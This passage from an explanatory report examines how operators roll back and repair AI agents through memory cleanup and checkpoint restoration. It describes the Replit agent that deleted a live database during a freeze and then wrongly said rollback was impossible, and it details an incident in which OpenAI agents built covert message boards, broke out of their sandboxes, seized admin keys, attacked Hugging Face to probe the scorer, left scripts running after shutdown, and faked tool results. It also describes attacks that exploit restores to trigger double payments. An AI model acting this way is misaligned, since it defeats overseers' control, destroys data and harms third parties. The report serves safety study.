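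But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for the alternative, which redid more of the work. One possible reason is that the check for clean support is lenient. A plan that sets both a destination and a budget can pass this check if a clean source supports only the destination, even when the budget came from the faulty memory.

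Some entries also mix harmful and useful content that is hard to separate. *memorywire* reports a test of seven recovery methods on a store with 30 harmful entries. Its score combines how much harmful content a method removes, how many useful memories it keeps and how well it prevents the harm from returning. Removing everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Wiping the store scores zero by design, because it keeps nothing useful. Detectors that looked for suspicious wording scored only 0.036, since the false memories sounded plausible. Only a wipe could automatically remove instructions embedded in otherwise true entries from trusted sources, so *memorywire* sets suspected cases aside for a person to review.

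Asking the agent to remove malicious content from its own memory is less reliable. When agents in *MemSecBench* had stored such content, they removed or neutralised it and kept all the required harmless memories in 56.1 per cent of cases. Results with other memory systems differed from those with the agent's built-in memory by up to 41.3 percentage points under otherwise matching conditions.

All these methods work less well if the records are incomplete. *Always-On Agents* points out that a summariser that doesn't preserve its sources destroys the records a later repair would need. Operators may then have to restore a snapshot or wipe the memory instead.

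### Testing and recording a repair

Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that a rollback should count as complete only for the parts that pass tests for residual influence. In their October 2026 survey of 683 papers, they found plenty of work on screening memories and blocking bad actions, but little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens when the agent resumes learning. They want deletion reports to list the stores and descendants the operators checked, the tests they ran, any traces they found and any places they couldn't reach.

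For the supplier example, a useful test would begin with a new invoice in a new session. The operators would then search every store for the account number and give the model any related entries directly, as in *MemCut*, in case the ordinary search had missed them. They would also need to run the saved payment script, check the bookkeeping agent, and repeat the tests after both agents had processed more invoices. Repeating the tests matters because, as Wang, Yu and colleagues' recurrence rate shows, a correct answer straight after a repair doesn't mean the memory is clean.

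Microsoft's guidance on agent memory would make such a search easier. It recommends logging every time an agent creates, reads, changes or deletes a memory, along with who or what did it, when, and where the content came from. It also recommends tracking where memories spread, keeping enough history for a rollback, and letting users delete entries one at a time or in bulk. A log of reads is especially useful because it can show which later decisions relied on a bad entry.

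In its description of memory security in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft says the assistant records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs. This covers part of the path from a memory's source to its influence on later interactions, but tracing the whole path remains a goal.

Keeping a full history can conflict with a user's request to forget something. A snapshot or log kept for rollback may still contain a secret the user asked the agent to delete, and restoring that snapshot would bring the secret back. Operators therefore need to keep a list of deletions outside the snapshot and reapply it after every restoration.

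## Can restoring an agent's saved state undo its actions?

Restoring an agent's saved state can undo changes to anything the checkpoint covers, such as project files or a local database. It can't undo external effects, such as a payment or a sent email. It can also cause new harm, because an agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again.

### What agent checkpoints save

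Of the systems that Wu and colleagues examined, LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent framework's own state, Hermes and Cline save the project files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine.

| System | What it saves | When it saves | What a restoration does |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps | Resumes from the chosen point and reruns everything after it |
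| CrewAI | Task progress, task outputs and the agents' memory | After each completed task, unless the developer chooses otherwise | Resumes without rerunning completed tasks |
| Hermes | Project files | Before the agent edits a file or runs a command that Hermes recognises as destructive | Returns the files to the chosen version and removes the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Project files, each copy linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Returns the files, the task history or both |
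| E2B | The virtual machine's files, working memory and running programs | When the developer's program requests it | Starts a new virtual machine from the copy |

Default settings can limit what a user can restore. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and skips any file larger than 10 MB. If an agent overwrites a large data file, a user who restores the project gets the code back but not the data. A copy of a virtual machine misses much less but takes more time and storage.

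### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a rollback repaired serious damage because the damage was to data it could restore. Technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent did this during a "code and action freeze", which meant that nobody was to change the live system. The freeze didn't involve the model's weights, and it evidently didn't block the agent's access to the database.

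The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In posts quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible because every version of the database was gone, but that "the rollback did work". The Stack reported that Replit's quick-start documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. The documentation also listed the conversation with the agent, so a full rollback would have removed the agent's record of the deletion and left nothing in its context to discourage it from doing the same again.

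Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases helps most, because a mistake in development then damages only a test copy.

In the essay *Remediation*, software engineer Vanlightly compares this with an incident involving Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent. The agent tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one to the folder that didn't exist. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in the missing folder. Vanlightly argues that recovery should rely on controls outside the agent, such as logs, older versions of the data and read-only backups, because an agent that is wrong about what it has done will often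 be wrong about how to undo it.

### Five ways a restoration can go wrong

In slightly simplified notation, Wu and colleagues describe the situation after a restoration as

X = (s_K(c), ρ, W(r))

K is the set of components inside the recovery boundary, and s_K(c) is their state at time c, when the system saved the checkpoint. ρ is the state of the agent's other components, and W(r) is the state of the outside world at time r, when the system restores the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues identify five kinds of failure that can occur when these states are inconsistent with one another.

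Incomplete coverage means the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. Suppose an agent checks a configuration file and notes that it passed, but the checkpoint saves only the note, not the file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from its original template, and the agent puts an unchecked version into service.

An inconsistent checkpoint combines parts of an agent's state from different times. For example, an agent might repair a security flaw and test the repair. If the user then restores the files from before the repair but keeps the conversation from after the test, as Cline allows, the agent may submit the flawed code as tested.

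An external mismatch occurs when the world has changed since the checkpoint. For example, an agent may have saved a list of employees who should receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company and somebody then restores the old list, the agent will send documents to a former employee.

Divergent replay happens when a restored agent repeats a step and gets a different result. Suppose an agent runs a random selection of tests before a software release and one test finds a defect, but the agent crashes before saving the result. Restored from its last checkpoint, it draws a different selection, misses the defect and releases the software. Someone who wanted the software released could keep restoring the checkpoint until the tests passed.

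An unrecorded external effect is one that persists after the agent has lost its record of causing it. For example, an agent might obtain a new access key for a cloud service and crash before writing it down. After being restored, the agent requests another key, and the original stays active but untracked.

An attacker can provoke such failures without tampering with the checkpoint. In one of Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, Cline saved a checkpoint just before setting up mail forwarding on a disposable test mailbox. After setting it up, Cline switched to the user's real mailbox for a harmless check. A malicious tool then caused an error, and the user restored the task history to the checkpoint. The mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so when Cline repeated the forwarding step, it began forwarding the user's real email.

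### One approval, two payments

Another demonstration used LangGraph to pay an invoice twice on a single approval:

1. The user approves the invoice. LangGraph saves a checkpoint in which the payment is approved but not yet made.
2. The agent sends the payment, and the payment service carries it out.
3. As part of the same step, the agent requests a receipt from a server that the attacker controls. The server returns an error, so the step never finishes and LangGraph saves no new checkpoint.
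4. LangGraph resumes from the last checkpoint, in which the payment is still approved but not yet made.
5. The agent pays the invoice again.

The payment service and LangGraph both worked as designed. The attacker only had to return an error at the right moment, and an ordinary network fault at that moment could have had the same result.

Recording the payment before making it doesn't solve the problem. If the program crashes after the record but before the payment, the restored agent finds the record and never pays. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to online resources. They interrupted each task between the action and its record, then restored the latest checkpoint. Recovery failed 93.8 per cent of the time when the action came first and 96.9 per cent when the record came first. These are failure rates for crashes at the worst possible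 moment, and they don't measure how often such crashes occur.

### How common the failures are

Wu and colleagues also ran a broader test of 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems, for 1,735 runs in all. They let each task finish, then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the steps after it where necessary.

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Divergent replay | 67.7% |
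| Incomplete coverage | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 28.2% |
| External mismatch | 11.4% |
| Unrecorded external effect | 2.3% |

The last figure is low because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or a simulated household, and few had any lasting effect on an outside service. It is therefore weak evidence about agents that pay invoices or send messages, for which the 96 interrupted tasks are a better guide.

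Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the affected information could have changed the outcome of the task, so the high figures don't mean that two-thirds of restorations do harm. But when they picked 30 of the failures and tried to exploit them by giving the agent malicious instructions, all 30 attacks worked.

Restoring worked better when the checkpoint copied more of the system at once. E2B had no incomplete coverage or inconsistent checkpoints, whereas coverage was incomplete in 86 per cent of LangGraph's runs and 95 per cent of CrewAI's. Every inconsistent checkpoint came from Hermes or Cline, which can restore files and conversation to different points in time. But even with E2B, replay diverged in about half the runs, because a language model can produce different output each time it starts from the same point.

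More precise records would prevent some of the mismatches. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on context, most often "now" and "current state". If an agent saves a plan to delete everything older than "now" and resumes a week later, it will delete more. They recommend saving exact times, versions and names instead.

### Making a repeated request harmless

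Payment services often let the sender attach a unique identifier to each request. If the same identifier arrives twice, the service returns the original result and doesn't pay again. This works well for ordinary programs, which repeat a request exactly.

Using identifiers to catch repeated requests can fail when a language model writes the request. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that makes up an identifier and transfers $500 to Bob. After a crash and a restoration, the agent sends the transfer again with a different identifier, so the bank treats it as new and Bob receives $1,000. They tested this with a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs with a restoration led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without one produced none.

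That is a small test of one model, but the explanation is convincing. It also suggests a simple improvement, which is to have the surrounding software choose the identifier instead of the model. If the software derived it from the invoice number, the restored agent would send the same identifier again.

Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete Alice's data, and a manager grants a single-use permission. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to the moment just after it received the permission and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, this worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the permission was genuine. It failed when the server kept its own list of used permissions, which the restoration didn't change.

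Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or related problems in all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed, and none of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would take place only once. They propose a program, ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as identifiers and times:

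- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If the request reuses a spent permission, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but had not yet built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often it would make the right choice. A model that compares requests by purpose could mistake a legitimate second payment of $500 to Bob for a repeat of the first.

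### Reversing an action

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a payment and the agent's record of it were in the same database, a transaction could keep them consistent. Usually they are in databases run by different organisations, so the agent's operator has to use a compensating action, a further step that counteracts the original one. A refund, for example, returns the customer's money, but the customer may have gone without it for a week.

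*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that links compensating actions to local checkpoints. The software intercepts the agent's database requests and, before each change, saves the rows that the change will affect. To roll back, it undoes the changes in reverse order, then restores the agent's files and running programs to the same moment. It blocks any request it couldn't reverse. On 50 database tasks, the software added about 3 per cent to the completion time.

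The working version handles only SQL databases, the most common kind. The test measured speed but not how often recovery succeeds. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else is changing the data the agent works on.

Returning data to its earlier state can destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent's tool edit a text file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved file. The restoration erased the later edit every time. A more careful method compared three versions of the file and removed only the agent's edit if the other person had changed a different paragraph. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also destroyed a row someone had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent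 started.

### Sorting actions before the agent takes them

Because some actions have no good remedy, Waghmare and Sufi propose deciding in advance how reversible each one is, and how much freedom the agent should have to take it:

| Class | What it takes to recover | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading from a database | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy, if no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Go ahead, then tell the user |
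| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside organisation, or effort without a clear limit | Closing a browser tab with an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can fully recover it | Sending private information to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

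An action the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. An action's class also depends on the circumstances. In Chromium (Chrome's open-source counterpart) and Firefox, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box, but in Safari it did not. None of the three browsers restored a draft in a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools this way and rated 115 of them R4. They also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rules would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have required it in 18. The other 11 actions were visits to web pages, which their rules treat as possible leaks once the agent has read data, because an agent can hide private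 information in the address it requests.

The rules did not reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 harmless runs, they would have produced 1,904 requests for approval (about 1.6 per run), nine more than the simpler rule. The runs were also only recordings, so nobody had to answer the requests. A user who sees several a day may start approving them without reading them.

The classifications are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original ones, and most of the others were stricter. An operator could still use the five classes to plan permissions, but should test the recovery method for any important tool before relying on its rating.

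### Restoring the files but keeping the lesson

Rolling back a model's weights removes what it has learned but does not undo its actions. Some newer agent tools instead restore the agent's files and conversation, leave its weights unchanged, and let it keep a note about what went wrong.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a command for returning to an earlier checkpoint when it gets stuck. Before going back, the agent summarizes what it tried and why it failed, and the software adds this summary to the restored conversation. In one task, an agent had repaired a software library and then ran another program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. It returned to a checkpoint just before that mistake, so it kept its repairs and got the original files back. The summary included the setting to avoid, and the agent completed the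 task.

On 82 long engineering tasks, the agent succeeded 62.2 per cent of the time without rewinding and 87.8 per cent with it. When it rewound without the note, it succeeded only 51.2 per cent of the time, less often than if it had never rewound, probably because it kept repeating the same mistake. When it kept the note but did not restore the files, the rate was 43.9 per cent.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated science experiments. An agent using the DeepSeek-V3 model succeeded in 76.75 per cent of tasks with both restoration and notes, 69.37 per cent with restoration alone and 70.48 per cent with notes alone.

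The agent's notes have to separate lessons from facts that the restoration has made false. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, picks it up and later returns to a checkpoint from before it opened the drawer. It is still useful for the agent to know where it found the key, but a note saying that it has the key is now wrong. Yu and colleagues therefore keep general knowledge and a history of past attempts in the notes, and take the agent's current situation only from the checkpoint.

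Keeping the lesson is a good idea when the agent has made an honest mistake and the note describes it correctly. If the lesson itself is harmful, the note can preserve it through the restoration, as any other contaminated memory can. For the hypothetical refund agent, restoring the shop's order records would not remove its habit of granting wrongful refunds. AgentRewind also can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, because it restores only the workspace files and the agent's context.

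### When going back made losses worse: Knight Capital

Automated systems had this problem long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital tried to fix a fault in its trading software by removing new code, but this made the fault worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one. All eight still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with this marker arrived on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started running Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares,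 but Knight had accidentally disabled this check in 2005, so the server kept sending orders without limit.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The marked orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss came from removing the new code.

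In Wu and colleagues' terms, this was an external mismatch. Knight returned the servers to their earlier software, but incoming orders still carried a marker that the earlier software interpreted differently. That software had been safe only while it received no such orders. Restoring it also didn't reverse any of the trades.

Knight had no procedure for halting its order system when it malfunctioned, and the SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If the staff had disconnected the servers first, removing the wrong code would not have sent more orders to the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

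## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show?

The incident showed that cleaning up a server does little good if the same models resume the same tasks. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI replaced a server that its agents had been using to pass messages. Two days later, agents built a new message board on the replacement, and some of them went on to break into Hugging Face. A different model later used material the earlier agents had left behind. Rolling back the first model's weights would not have removed that material.

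### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can reach. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal package server. The server did not keep different agents' activity separate, and the agents turned it into a message board.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first request for help to 12 May. An agent in training needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes.

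The incident happened during reinforcement learning, so the agents' behaviour could affect the weights. OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model mainly responsible for the incident. Unauthorised communication stayed at roughly the same rate throughout the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward.

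OpenAI thinks the improvised messages began as an extension of legitimate training, in which agents learn to work together through an official tool. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access. Halting or freezing the training then could have kept the habit from growing. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

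### The decision not to stop

In late June, agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI ran the evaluation without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

On 26 June, agents in one of these runs gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

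OpenAI doesn't give its reasons. Perhaps the alert seemed less alarming because agents are supposed to hack in a cyber evaluation. But a halt would have caused little disruption, since no customers depended on the run. It would also have ended the agents' control of the server after about a day. Instead, the agents kept control until late on 4 July, when their activity overloaded the server and it stopped working.

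Stopping that run would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from new runs that started on 7 July. It would have helped more if OpenAI had used the time to find out why its agents were writing to each other. The responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the board's significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage a week later.

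### A clean server and the same models

On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had administrator access. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July, they had a rebuilt version running with the known weaknesses blocked. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

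In terms of the formula π(θ, c, m, T), OpenAI had restricted the tools T and wiped a shared store from which agents could retrieve material m, but had not changed the weights θ.

On 8 July, agents regained internet access and started leaving messages again. The first board had consisted of files, but this time they wrote messages in folder names. The research model behind most of these agents had trained while the first board existed. In *What Happened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for repairing the server but continuing to train the models that had trained with the board.

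Axios also reports that training resumed after the repair, but OpenAI's technical report mentions only cyber evaluations. If the runs that led to the attack were only evaluations, there was no learning to pause, and OpenAI would have had to keep the runs halted or use different weights.

### From a request for help to an attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

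OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. One of them discovered that it could create folders on the package server. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible and realising that other agents could read the folder names, it posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

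The agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task within hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many were in both groups. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

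OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent took this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

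### What remained when agents stopped or went back

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity against Hugging Face fell considerably, partly because the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

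The message board was still there, and a later group of agents found it. They adopted a method the first group had developed for signing messages, which let agents prove who had written them. Ending the earlier runs had stopped the first group from acting, but other agents could still learn from what it had written.

Some agents also returned to an earlier state when their sandboxes reset, which erased their recent memory but left their messages on the board. One agent later saw messages it did not remember sending. The board was outside what Wu and colleagues call the recovery boundary, so agents saved backups of their notes there.

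Ending an agent's run did not necessarily end the programs it had started. Some agents left scripts in their sandboxes that, after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped, would report to the board on how the scorer worked. At least one of these scripts sent part of the command that started the scorer. An operator who wants to halt such an agent therefore has to shut down its whole sandbox.

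### Material left for another model

On 13 July, agents stole the signing key that the package server used to verify logins and could then create their own administrator logins. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code for creating such logins in a part of the server that anyone could read. They used them to regain administrator access, then took control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research environment.

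OpenAI says this second model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The material it found was enough to get in, so it didn't need to have learned the first model's habits.

Rolling back the first model on 14 July, to a checkpoint from before it learned to use message boards, would not have changed the second model's weights or removed the key and code from the server. To prevent the second break-in, OpenAI would have had to clean the server and replace the key, so that logins created with the old key no longer worked. A rollback before 8 July might have helped indirectly, if agents with the older weights had never stolen the key.

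Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, warned at the Black Hat security conference in August that a model that gains forbidden access "can leave the door open for other agents", according to IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026). Operators who find such a break-in therefore need to check what every other agent with access to the same systems could read, including agents that run on unrelated models.

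### Containment in stages

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, which led it to connect the two incidents.

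| Date | What OpenAI did | What this affected |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs | The agents' actions |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Future actions, and material left on the server |
| By 23 July | Reported all workloads of the research model's family shut down, and locked the weights | Actions and access to the weights |
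| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the research model and models derived from it | Learning and actions |
| 29 July | Found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family | A copy it had missed |

Stopping the runs first made sense because the agents were still doing damage. The next steps were to disable the repositories and remove the accounts, which would have outlasted the runs. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected machines and later removed the package server from this research environment.

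OpenAI locked the model's weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. This prevented anyone from using the model by accident but, unlike rolling back the weights, did not remove what it had learned. Locking them was reasonable for a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, but a company whose customers depended on a model would usually need another version to replace it.

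The dates also show how hard it can be to stop every copy. It is unclear what training and inference OpenAI still had to stop on 25 July if all workloads of the model family had shut down by 23 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report only that the workloads "were reported shut down", so some may have been missing from the reports. In an update on 28 July to *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), the company said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It found the overlooked checkpoint the next day. The statement may have been true of the version it described, but it didn't cover every version in the family.

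OpenAI doesn't say exactly what it counted as a derived model, or whether that included models trained on the research model's output. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover whether such output influenced released models.

In response, OpenAI paused some of its training and set new rules for shutting down runs. It also estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left time to stop them. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour.

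### Why the message board came back

If the agents built the second board because of a habit learned in training, returning to earlier weights on 6 July might have prevented the attack. OpenAI thinks such a habit probably contributed, because training had reinforced this kind of communication. The software developer Simon Willison also suspects that training is the key to what went wrong (*My comment on Now we have a timeline*, 2026).

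But OpenAI may not have had a useful checkpoint to return to. The research model's reinforcement learning began in May or June, and agents were already leaving notes on the server by mid-May. OpenAI might have had to abandon most or all of that training.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had also released to the public. The investigators give only a combined figure for how many agents OpenAI launched, so it isn't possible to calculate which model's agents were more likely to join. The split therefore can't establish that the habit was specific to the research model, though it seems to support that idea.

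The agents may also have been capable enough to invent a message board without having learned to. The agent that asked for the protein file in May had no earlier board to copy, as far as OpenAI knows. In July, the agent that started the main board did not know that others had started a smaller one elsewhere on the server about five hours earlier. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. If general ability was the main cause, a rollback would have had to return to a much less capable model to help.

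GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, agents learned to use improvised channels during the training of several of its models. It doesn't list all of those models, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have learned to do something similar.

The tasks themselves clearly had a large effect. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The remaining 7 per cent came from the 700 tasks that some model had solved, so the relative likelihood that a task would come up is

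(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Some of this difference may be due to reasoning time, because agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to find and use the board. The tasks were the same after OpenAI rebuilt the server, so agents still had the same reason to look for help.

Unsolvable tasks only partly explain the agents' behavior. An agent with an impossible task could have given up and reported the problem, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. The agents also had to think of contacting other agents and be willing to break the rules to do it.

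The evidence that the impossible tasks contributed to the behavior is stronger than the evidence for a learned habit, because it compares solved and unsolved tasks within the same evaluation. The evidence for a habit is mainly timing and trends during training. Plausibly, the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to seek help, and training made them quicker to seek it from each other. If so, replacing or removing those tasks would have been a sensible precaution whether or not OpenAI rolled back the weights.

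The agents' instructions and software also affected the likelihood of an attack. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside systems while attempting ExploitGym. With the system prompt and harness from the released version of ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and "could" suggests that this was among the better results. Still, the large reduction required no change to the weights, so a rollback was not the only way to make an attack less likely.

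A more direct test would run the research model's July weights and its earliest checkpoint on the same mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a secure copy of the July environment. A rollback would probably have helped if agents with the early weights rarely contacted one another, even when their tasks were impossible, but it would have made little difference if they did so as often as those with the July weights. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Hacker-Opus.

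Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test because OpenAI had already deactivated the research model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the weights had made the model safer but harder to study. The investigation's agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and anything that happened after 13 July.

The investigators' account of the attack also has limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although the investigators say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and they didn't get a nearly complete set until their third. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents running on the same model had joined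 the attack. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

METR has since called for outside experts to have much broader access after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would include running the models involved and analysing their training data.

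## What changes when a model keeps learning after release?

A model that keeps learning after release gradually becomes different from the one its developer tested. If it picks up a fault, restoring its earlier weights also discards everything useful it has learned from users since then. As of late 2026, the leading released models don't appear to learn this way. They adapt through memory, new instructions and periodic retraining, and their weights stay fixed between versions.

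### How released models adapt in 2026

Most of the evidence on whether models keep learning after release comes from researchers outside the big AI companies. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models. Around May, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, described memory features as widely used and weight changes after release as a subject of research. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, from November 2026, still says developers train language models once and then freeze them. Companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so outsiders can't easily check these claims.

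Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish learning within one session, learning saved in an external store, and learning that changes the system's own parameters. The first two are already common and can achieve a lot. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent doesn't need a new model to get better at finding information, choosing tools or checking that a task is finished.

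Companies also learn from users through periodic retraining, as OpenAI did when it used people's ratings in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. They can test the finished version that each round produces, and they can always go back to an earlier one.

Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep updating a model's weights after release, because a coding assistant with fixed weights may repeat a mistake that the same customer has corrected many times.

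### Why tests, rollbacks and halts become less reliable

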